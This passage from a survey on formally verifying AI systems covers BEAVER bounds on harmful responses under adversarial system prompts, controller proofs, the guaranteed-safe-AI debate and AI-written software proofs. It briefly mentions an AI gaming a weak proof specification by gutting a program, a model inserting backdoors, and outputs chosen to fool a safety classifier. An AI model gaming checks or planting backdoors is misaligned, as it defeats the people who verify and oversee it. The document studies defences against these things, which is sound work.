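4. Update the bounds on the probability that a response passes. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that have passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total for those that have failed.

The check can be any program that always returns the same result for the same text. BEAVER stops when no open branch is more probable than a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on model runs.

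Suppose a model should decline a request. It answers "No", which passes, with probability 0.7, and "Sure", which fails, with probability 0.2. Longer answers that begin with "No" have a total probability of 0.02, as do longer answers that begin with "Sure". All other answers share the remaining 0.06.

| Branch chosen | Probability | Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 1 | Run the model | 0 | 1 |
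| "No", unfinished | 0.72 | Run the model | 0 | 1 |
| "No", finished (A) | 0.7 | Check: passes | 0.7 | 1 |
| "Sure", unfinished | 0.22 | Run the model | 0.7 | 1 |
| "Sure", finished (B) | 0.2 | Check: fails | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The gap between the bounds is the 0.1 that BEAVER hasn't explored. The bounds are valid after every step, because BEAVER counts everything unexplored as failing for the lower bound and as passing for the upper bound. This is branch and bound again, with beginnings of responses in place of partly fixed activation patterns.

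A real vocabulary has around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely extensions of each branch. It adds the probability of the discarded extensions to the upper bound, which keeps the bounds valid.

Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no method that extends one branch per model run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs, so a better search order can't reduce the work. A faster verifier would have to settle many branches without visiting them, which would probably require analysing the weights.

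### What BEAVER certified

The experiments used five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The largest has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, which was the largest complete transformer in the weight-based experiments. BEAVER can handle models this large because it only has to run them.

Each prompt combined a request with an adversarial system prompt, a set of standing instructions that pushed the model to misbehave. There were three tasks:

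- **Privacy.** The prompt lists five names with their email addresses and asks for the address of a sixth person. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron email collection.
- **Code security.** The model continues a C or C++ file from just before a line known to be insecure. A response fails if a rule-based detector finds an insecure pattern.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a sentence. A response fails if a classifier gives any beginning of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

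A prompt counts as "risky" if the probability of passing is provably below 90 percent, and as "safe" if it is provably at least 90 percent. Otherwise the prompt remains unresolved. With 300 prompts per task and five models, each row of the table covers 1,500 cases.

| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Open | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
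| Code security | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

BEAVER certified 1,073 of the 4,500 cases (24 percent) as safe. All but two of the toxicity cases it certified came from two of the five models, both Qwen3.

"Safe" is a weak label here because a model can fail one time in ten and still qualify. At that rate, someone who sent the same prompt seven times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one bad response.

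Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws random responses and adds the probability of each new one to its bounds. With the same budget, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky for toxicity, 1.2 times as many for code security, and about the same number for privacy. Drawing a 32-token response takes 32 model runs, and a repeated response does not change the bounds.

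But this baseline is much weaker than an ordinary statistical test. The budget of 2,500 runs is enough for about 78 responses of 32 tokens. A model that passes 90 percent of the time would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing on 40 or fewer of them. A statistical test would probably have identified most of the risky toxicity prompts with almost as much certainty as BEAVER. BEAVER's verdicts don't depend on which responses happen to be drawn, but the factor of 7.6 overstates its practical advantage.

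### Why long responses are a problem

On privacy, the average gap between the bounds was at most 0.043 for every model. On toxicity it was between about 0.2 and 0.4, even though the team set the tolerance ten times lower. No experiment varied length alone, and these tasks also differ in how many outputs are possible, since there are far more ways to finish a sentence than to give an email address.

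Verification should get harder as responses get longer, because each response becomes less probable. If a model gives each token of a response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of 0.19 at 16 tokens, 0.03 at 32 and about 0.00003 at 100. A verifier would need about 19,000 such 100-token responses to account for half of the total probability. At 1,000 tokens, it would need about 3 × 10^45.

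Longer responses make safety harder to prove than risk. In a check like the toxicity one, a bad phrase near the start makes every continuation fail, so BEAVER can count the whole branch as failing at once, but it can count a response as passing only when the response is complete.

Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 500 chains of reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and used BEAVER to bound the answer that followed each chain. In 301 chains, the model decided to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER certified only one of the resulting answers as safe and nine as risky. It could not decide the other 291 because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and each wording was too improbable for BEAVER to explore.

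These bounds are also conditional on the sampled chain of reasoning. For a second reasoning model, seven of ten toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. A bound for the prompt alone would therefore have to cover the possible chains, which are usually much longer than 32 tokens.

Lowering the tolerance settles more prompts, but the number of runs rises quickly. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 300 code-security prompts:

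| Tolerance | Model runs per prompt | Average gap | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.39 | 100 | 24 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.25 | 104 | 53 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.15 | 108 | 93 | 99 |

Most of the newly settled prompts were safe. But even the results in the last row are far from ruling out rare failures. To prove that a model fails less than once in a million responses, BEAVER would have to shrink the unexplored probability below one in a million.

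Restricting which tokens the model may choose also helps. With settings that favour likely tokens and exclude all but the top 20, the number of safe prompts on this task rose from 53 to 189, and only nine remained undecided. If the model always picks the likeliest token, it has only one response to each prompt, so checking that response is enough. Such a certificate holds only for those settings, which anyone who downloads the weights can change.

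Two identical runs of BEAVER also differed on three to six of 300 verdicts, because the software that served the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. The bounds from a run are therefore exact only for the probabilities BEAVER received in that run.

### Bounding harm from one side

To show only that a model can produce harmful text, a verifier needn't examine every possible response. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, wherever they choose to search.

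They use this freedom to guide the search with the model's internal values. They average these values separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, take the difference between the two averages, and favour probable branches whose values point in the same direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less, but the bound is still valid.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a response counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no harmful response. At one common setting, this gave a statistical upper limit of about 5 percent on the probability of a harmful response. With the same budget, the guided search proved a lower limit of about 0.00004 percent. A harmful response is therefore possible, but its probability remains uncertain by a factor of about 100,000. Some of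 the other lower limits were below 10^−30, which has no practical meaning.

A lower bound on harm cannot certify a prompt as safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER, it certified 20 of 50 toxicity prompts as risky for Gemma 3 12B, while BEAVER certified 47.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) turns the tree for one prompt into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. A standard program called a model checker can then work out properties of sequences of events, such as how likely the text is to use more male than female terms at some point. To limit the number of states, the tool keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen total probability.

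For Mistral 7B, generating five tokens after "The player won because" produced a chain of about 255,000 states, and the analysis took more than 13 hours. At each step, the tool kept enough of the likeliest tokens to cover 80 percent of the probability, up to a limit of 15 tokens. After five tokens, the chain might therefore cover as little as 33 percent of the total probability, or less where the tool hit that limit. The answers are exact for the shortened chain, but a result of zero doesn't show that the model never produces the text being checked for.

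Even so, a truncated tree can reveal differences between models that a single response does not. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of a harmful response at 0.004 for one model and 0.211 for another, although both refused every request when they always chose the most likely token.

### From one prompt to a distribution

Each of these results applies to only one prompt, and changing a single word requires a new calculation. To draw conclusions about many prompts, researchers define a probability distribution over them, draw a random sample, and calculate a confidence interval.

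Wadhwa and colleagues did this by drawing their 300 prompts per task at random from a larger collection. For Gemma 3 12B on privacy, BEAVER certified 145 of the 300 as risky. Therefore, with 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the collection is risky for that model, and this lower bound is slightly higher for the other four. The paper's introduction gives 42 percent for all three tasks, but the detailed results support it only for privacy, since the lowest figures are 27 percent for code security and 14 percent for toxicity.

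The true share of risky prompts could exceed the interval's upper end, because open prompts count as not risky. The collections are also small. At the average speed of 0.4 seconds per prompt, BEAVER could have checked all 10,000 prompts in the privacy collection in little more than an hour.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing sets of prompts as graphs, including sets too large to check exhaustively. In one example, each node is a question, edges join related questions, and a random path through the graph becomes a conversation. The program samples conversations and bounds the probability that one leads to a harmful answer. The team found with 95 percent confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial distribution. They also tested a model that interprets images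 from a car and found that at least 90 percent of its responses were unsafe in right-turn scenarios in the rain.

This approach doesn't need access to token probabilities, and longer responses only make each sample slower to produce, so it is the only method here that suits a commercial model with long answers. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that no stronger guarantee is possible for such systems, because some failures are inevitable across so many possible inputs.

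Random sampling works better for showing that a model fails often than that it fails rarely. If 300 random prompts produce no failure, the failure rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure. More importantly, an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and the prompt that works can be one that random sampling would almost never draw.

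The automatic check can be wrong too, and statistics can bound its error rate in the same way. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives such a bound for a language model that judges another model's responses. The guarantee no longer holds if the prompts, the system prompt or the model being judged changes after certification.

Randomized smoothing can cover every small change to one prompt without assuming a distribution. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to 50 harmful prompts, testing how often a detector still flags randomly altered versions of each. It uses that rate to calculate a guarantee covering either every limited edit of the prompt or every limited addition to its end. Each guarantee has 99 percent confidence and uses a million samples. The full set of experiments took about two weeks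 on eight GPUs.

### Covering every state of a small environment

If a language model controls a system with a limited number of states, a verifier can run the model in every state the system could reach. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe the initial state to the model in words and read an action from its reply. They add every state that action could lead to, then repeat the process for each new state until no more appear. A model checker then computes the exact probability of an accident.

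In one environment, the model has to cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice without falling into a hole, and only a third of its moves go in the intended direction. Four of five small language models fell in with a probability of 96 to 98 percent, compared with 18 percent for a conventional program trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had no chance of falling in, but it could never reach the goal because it could reach only four cells and the shortest route uses seven.

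The guarantee covers every state that can arise in the environment, so it is broader than a certificate for a single prompt. It also applies to the whole system, including the program that turns the model's replies into actions. But results for one state don't carry over to another, so the method has to run the model once per state. In a simplified stock market, Llama 3.2 3B could reach 691 states, and checking them took 11 minutes. The check didn't finish within five hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

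The researchers also fixed the random seed, so that each state always led to the same action, and gave the model no memory of earlier steps. With memory, each history would count as a separate state. If every step had four possible outcomes, ten steps would produce about a million histories. Listing every state is impractical for an agent that browses the web or edits files.

### Replacing the model with an automaton

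A weighted automaton has a finite number of states but assigns a number to every possible text, so a proof about one could in principle cover all prompts. Agarwal and colleagues describe how to derive such an automaton from a table of a one-layer transformer's outputs. Each row stands for the beginning of a text, each column for an ending, and each entry is the model's output for the two joined.

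Suppose a model can write only the letter "a" and stops with a probability of 1/2 at each step. The first row of the table is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each later row is half the one above it, so the table has rank 1 and an automaton with one state reproduces it exactly. In general, the number of states needed equals the rank. If the rank is too large, the method keeps the most important patterns in the table, and the error for each text is at most a fixed factor times the size of what it discards.

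This error bound applies only to texts up to the length used to build the table, so the guarantee would cover all short texts, but longer ones only if they are rare enough to ignore. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer, where the table would quickly become too large to build.

They also propose a test that compares samples of a model's text with an existing automaton. Ignoring constant factors, it needs hundreds of millions of samples for texts of up to two tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000. They state as a theorem that the test can distinguish any distance below a threshold from any distance above it. No test with a fixed number of samples can do this, because models just either side of the threshold are almost indistinguishable. Even if a test could establish that the total difference in probability was below 0.01, the model could still produce harmful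 text up to 0.5 percentage points more often than the automaton.

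## Which safety properties can be written down

A verifier can prove only a condition that someone has written as a formula or a program. Engineers have written such conditions for some neural networks, and a proof can then answer a practical question, such as whether a car keeps a safe distance. Much of the dispute over verifying general AI is about whether anyone could write such conditions for a system that answers any question or acts on its own.

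### One advisory from a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet;
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own;
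- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second.

The network scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One of the ten properties in the 2017 Reluplex work is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In symbols, if

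1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

Instruments can measure every quantity here, and the condition covers a whole range of encounters. Queries of this kind could take days in 2017, but the best tools now settle each one within two minutes.

The property is weaker than it sounds, though. Two aircraft 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second pass each other in less than a second, so even a correct advisory would come too late to do much. The proof rules out an absurd answer, but it does not show that an aircraft following the network's advice stays clear of others, because that depends on the whole series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds.

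### Controllers in a loop

To prove something about the aircraft or car itself, a verifier needs equations for how the vehicle moves. The network reads the current state and chooses an action, the equations give the next state, and the cycle repeats. ARCH-COMP, an annual exercise for verifiers of physical systems, has a category for such closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 benchmarks. The organisers run every tool on the same hardware but deliberately publish no ranking.

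In the cruise-control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration ten times a second. The car in front starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must not fall below 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. This is a real safety requirement, but the proof covers only one braking manoeuvre on a straight road, with starting speeds known to within 0.2 metres per second.

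VerticalCAS is a closed-loop system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has three inputs and 100 ReLUs. The danger zone is a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The pilot has some freedom in how to respond. After "clear of conflict", for example, the pilot can choose among three vertical accelerations, so ten such advisories in a row give 59,049 possible sequences of accelerations. The model assumes the intruder always flies level.

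Repeating the cycle also compounds the verifier's errors. Take a device whose distance x from its target grows by a fifth at every step unless a controller pushes back:

new x = 1.2·x + u.

Suppose the controller sets u to −0.5·x, limited to the range from −1 to 1. From any x between −1 and 1, the next value is 0.7·x, so the device quickly approaches its target. A verifier that keeps separate intervals for x and u does not record that u always opposes x, so it can only place the next value between −1.7 and 1.7. After four steps its interval extends past 6, although the true value is within 0.24 of the target.

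The ARCH-COMP tools therefore keep a formula connecting the action to the state. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN team, combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval. CORA uses zonotopes with polynomial terms. The benchmark controllers hold each action until the next reading, but immrax handles only controllers that react continuously, so its proofs apply to a slightly idealised version of the system.

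### Certificates that hold for all time

Following the loop step by step proves properties only for a limited time, such as the next five or twenty seconds. A Lyapunov function can prove that a system settles at a target and stays there, however long it runs. It assigns each state a number V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. The verifier only needs to check that V falls over a single step from every state in a region.

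For the device above, V = |x| works whenever x is strictly between −5 and 5. When |x| is at most 2, the distance shrinks by 30 percent per step. Beyond 2, the controller applies its maximum push and the new distance is 1.2·|x| − 1, which is smaller than |x| as long as |x| is below 5. At 5 the push and the drift cancel exactly, and past 5 the distance grows with every step.

A barrier certificate proves that the system never enters a set of unsafe states. It is a function B that is at most zero at every permitted starting state and above zero at every unsafe one, and no step of the system may take B from zero or below to above zero. If the device starts within 4 of the target and anything beyond 5 is unsafe, B = |x| − 4 works, because a step that starts within 4 of the target ends within 3.8 of it.

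For a more complicated system, V or B is too hard to guess by hand, so researchers usually train a second network to compute it. A verifier then checks the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate together. If it finds a counterexample, the researchers add that state to the training data, retrain and check again. At the target, V can't fall any further, so the property has no margin there. Researchers typically leave out a small region around the target or handle that region separately.

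These are some of the most meaningful proofs in the field, but they take a lot of computing time. The quadrotor proof, which took α,β-CROWN 22 hours, is one example.

Each of these certificates depends on the equations matching the device. If the device drifts by 60 percent per step instead of 20, the same controller gives a new x of 1.1·x, and the device slowly moves away from its target. The proof is still valid, but it applies to a device that drifts by 20 percent.

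### Properties that compare two runs

Engineers can sometimes specify how a network's output should respond to a change in its input even when nobody can say what the right output is. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, applies this approach to a network that estimates a mechanical part's remaining life from sensor readings. The researchers couldn't write down the true remaining life for every possible set of readings, but they could require that a small amount of sensor noise barely change the estimate and that worse signs of wear never raise it, a condition called monotonicity. Collins also contributed networks of this kind to VNN-COMP. Engineers use the estimates to plan maintenance, not to fly the aircraft, so this application seems a sensible place for a regulator to start.

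Taken literally, global robustness requires a classifier to give the same answer for every pair of similar inputs. No useful classifier can do this, because two inputs on either side of a boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues therefore require two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class only if the network is confident about both. An older, stricter version requires this if the network is confident about at least one. If the network confidently labels one input "walking" and hesitantly labels a nearby one "running", it violates the older version but not theirs. The weaker requirement is reasonable if a person reviews the hesitant answers, but less so if the system acts on them without review.

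The tests behind their 500-ReLU result included two networks in practical use, one that sorts particles at CERN and one that recognises a wearer's activity from up to 561 inputs. They also checked the core of their soundness argument in Isabelle, a proof assistant, something few verifier developers have done.

Fukuda and colleagues changed what the search splits on. Their tool, SABRE, tracks the difference between the two runs at each neuron and splits on whether that difference is positive or negative. The two-ReLU network shows why this helps. If x1 and x2 each change by at most ε, then z1 and z2 each change by at most 2ε. A linear relaxation of the two ReLU differences bounds the change in y by 3ε. Now split on the signs:

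- If z1 and z2 both rise, y rises by at most the sum of the two changes, which is twice the change in x1, or 2ε.
- If only one of them rises, y rises by at most that one's change, again 2ε.
- If neither rises, y doesn't rise.

So the bound is 2ε, which is exact, and the verifier didn't need to determine whether either ReLU was on or off. In a larger network, some error remains after all the signs are fixed, so the method is incomplete. SABRE solved more of the 817 test problems, some of them from ACAS Xu, than searches that split on individual neurons, and it took less time.

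Relational properties might suit language models because they don't require anyone to define a good answer, but they do require a list of input changes that should not affect the output, or should affect it in a known direction. For a wear sensor, that list follows from physics. It is harder to write for text, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that should often reverse the answer.

### What the successful cases have in common

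| System | Inputs per network | Written condition | Assumptions about the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, head-on property | 5 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | None, because it covers one advisory |
| Cruise control | 5 | Gap of at least 10 m plus 1.4 s of travel | Equations for both cars, and how hard the first one brakes |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | No approach within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally | A level intruder and a pilot with a few permitted responses |
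| Activity recognition | Up to 561 | Confident answers to similar inputs agree | None, because it concerns consistency only |

Except in activity recognition, there are few enough inputs for a verifier to split the input space directly. The inputs are all measurements or simple functions of measurements, so "distance below 100 feet" means the same thing in a formal specification as it does to a pilot. Where a condition concerns events in the world, someone has supplied a model of that world only a few lines long.

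A language model lacks all three, because its inputs are long texts, its outputs matter mostly for their meaning, and the effects of those outputs depend on who reads them and what the reader does next.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think this gap can be closed, and that it has to be. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general design with three parts:

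1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
2. A safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can check that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is correct.

The cruise-control benchmark already has this structure, with the equations of motion as the world model and the minimum gap as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the structure to far more capable systems. They would accept either an absolute proof of safety or a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

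They mainly argue that testing can't cover situations nobody has thought of, and that this becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and argue that proof is the only route to AI that people can control, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. They also argue that a powerful but untrusted AI could search for the proof, since a small, trusted program could check it. Because neural networks are opaque, they suggest having AI systems extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

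The part about finding proofs looks much stronger than in 2023, because AI systems now write very long machine-checked proofs. Extracting readable code from networks has progressed more slowly. The best explanations of trained networks that have led to proofs are for tasks like finding the largest of four numbers.

### The objections

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and apply to the physical world only to the extent that a model describes it accurately. Engineers have good equations for a car, but nobody has comparable ones for the AI threats people fear most, such as an engineered pathogen spreading through a population. Even with perfect equations, someone would have to measure the starting conditions in more detail than is possible. Dickson also doubts that AI progress will remove these obstacles in time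 to help.

A safety proof that assumes a world model leaves the risk that the model is wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of disaster is below one in a billion if the world model is right, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The proof then guarantees only that the overall risk is below about 1 percent. Lowering the proven bound a thousandfold would barely change that figure.

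Another objection is that deception and harm are hard to specify formally. Deception might mean stating what one believes to be false. Writing that as a formula would require identifying which of a model's internal values represent its beliefs, and the networks that researchers currently use to interpret those values can't yet be proved faithful even at a single layer. The formula also wouldn't cover statements that are true but misleading. Harm is no easier to specify, because the same paragraph of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner, depending on who reads it.

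Developers can write automatic checks on a response, but these test the text rather than its effects. A search for private email addresses, for example, would miss an address spelled out in words. A trained classifier can replace a written definition, but then the proof shows only that the classifier labels the output safe, and an AI system that searches hard for outputs with that label will tend to find unsafe ones that the classifier has mislabeled.

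### The replies

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that the world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for a range of possibilities. Suppose the device's drift is unknown and might be anything from 10 to 40 percent per step. Near the target, the distance still falls by at least a tenth per step, so the proof still holds, but the safe region shrinks. With a drift of 40 percent, the controller loses control at a distance of 2.5 instead of 5.

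A monitor can also detect signs that the model is failing. If the device moves in a way the model rules out, the monitor can hand control to a simpler backup, provided the backup can still handle the situation. Dalrymple's research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, included this kind of fallback from the start.

The specification for an AI system with a narrow job doesn't need to define all harm. For a system that balances an electricity grid, the specification could require keeping voltages and line loads within limits that engineers know.

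These are good answers for grids, aircraft and factories, but they are much less convincing for a general assistant. If a world model included every possible reaction of every user, almost any answer could end badly, and no useful system would pass verification. Restricting the system to narrow jobs avoids this problem only by giving up the generality that causes it. Someone would also have to ensure that people use the restricted system when unrestricted ones are available.

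*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence in a larger safety argument, alongside others such as expert judgement. Formal verification suits properties like containment and limits on what a system may do autonomously, and its value depends partly on how well the verified model matches the real system. Much of containment is a property of ordinary software, since whether a program lets an agent open a network connection, for example, doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

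### Verifying what an AI writes

If the AI's output is a program, a verifier can check the program instead of the AI. It doesn't matter whether the author is a person, a reliable model or a model trying to insert a backdoor, as long as the proof rules out the backdoor.

In the largest demonstration so far, Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs for 123 existing open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this work, a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Its co-authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who led the work on compact proofs for the Max-of-K transformer.

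*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses fuzz harnesses, short programs that feed random bytes to a library to see if it crashes. Many open-source projects already have them. The pipeline compiles the library and its harness into one executable, adding checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes. It then generates a theorem that the program never crashes, for any input below 64 megabytes and any response from the operating system that the model allows. Claude writes a proof for the proof checker Rocq. If there is a real bug, Claude patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version.

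This worked for 239 entry points and found hundreds of bugs, including some that only appear with inputs of tens of megabytes. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). By comparison, people needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

Nobody has to read those lines, but a user does have to trust the statement of the theorem, the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, the proof checker, and the computer it runs on. The models cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a type of processor far less common than the x86 chips in most servers. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long, because *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux.

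Stating the theorem is the harder problem. A harness normally calls the library in one fixed way, and the proof covers only those calls. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads a stream in chunks. Its harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof that this sequence never crashes would be correct. But suppose a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream, then asks for 40 more. The library should return the remaining 24, but it copies 40, the last 16 from memory outside the stream.

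Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any legal sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries as open challenges. Proofs about these harnesses would establish much more, but would be harder to find because they must cover sequences of any length.

Bugs also turn up in whatever the proof doesn't cover. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes a compression program with a verified core and an unverified part that reads ZIP files. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. For related reasons, Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean very different things by "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proving to specifying. They work for a company that sells verification,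 so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the stream example supports it.

The AI can exploit a weak specification too. For example, it can prove that a program never crashes by rewriting it to do nothing. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs a patch affected, and kept a log of all patches for auditing. Even if the checker accepts only valid proofs, a person still needs to review what they prove.

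Proving that AI-written programs meet their specifications is currently the most practical way to use formal proof to make AI safer. It could give people secure software, including the software that confines AI agents. But a program can have a proven property and still be harmful. Well-written ransomware, for example, also never crashes. And most of what a language model produces is advice, argument, or a series of actions rather than a program with a specification, so it is still unclear what to prove about it.

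### Proving which model answered

Proving which model produced a reply is different from formally verifying the model, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider prove that a reply came from a particular model. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each reply, it can then supply a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produced that output. A customer could detect a provider that had substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker who had altered the reply in transit.

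The method already works for very large models. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 110 tokens per second on a single GPU for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

That is thousands of times more parameters than GPT-2 small has, but the two kinds of proof show different things. FlashProve shows that y = f(x), where f is the committed model and x is one prompt that somebody has already sent. This cryptographic proof is valid even if y contains instructions for a weapon. A formal verifier has to show that f(x) is acceptable for every x in a set, including prompts nobody has tried.

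Provable inference could still be useful alongside a behavioural guarantee. A certificate for one set of weights doesn't help a customer whose provider runs a different set, and provable inference would let the customer check which set is running. Anthropic also suggests it could help check whether developers comply with agreements to slow AI development.
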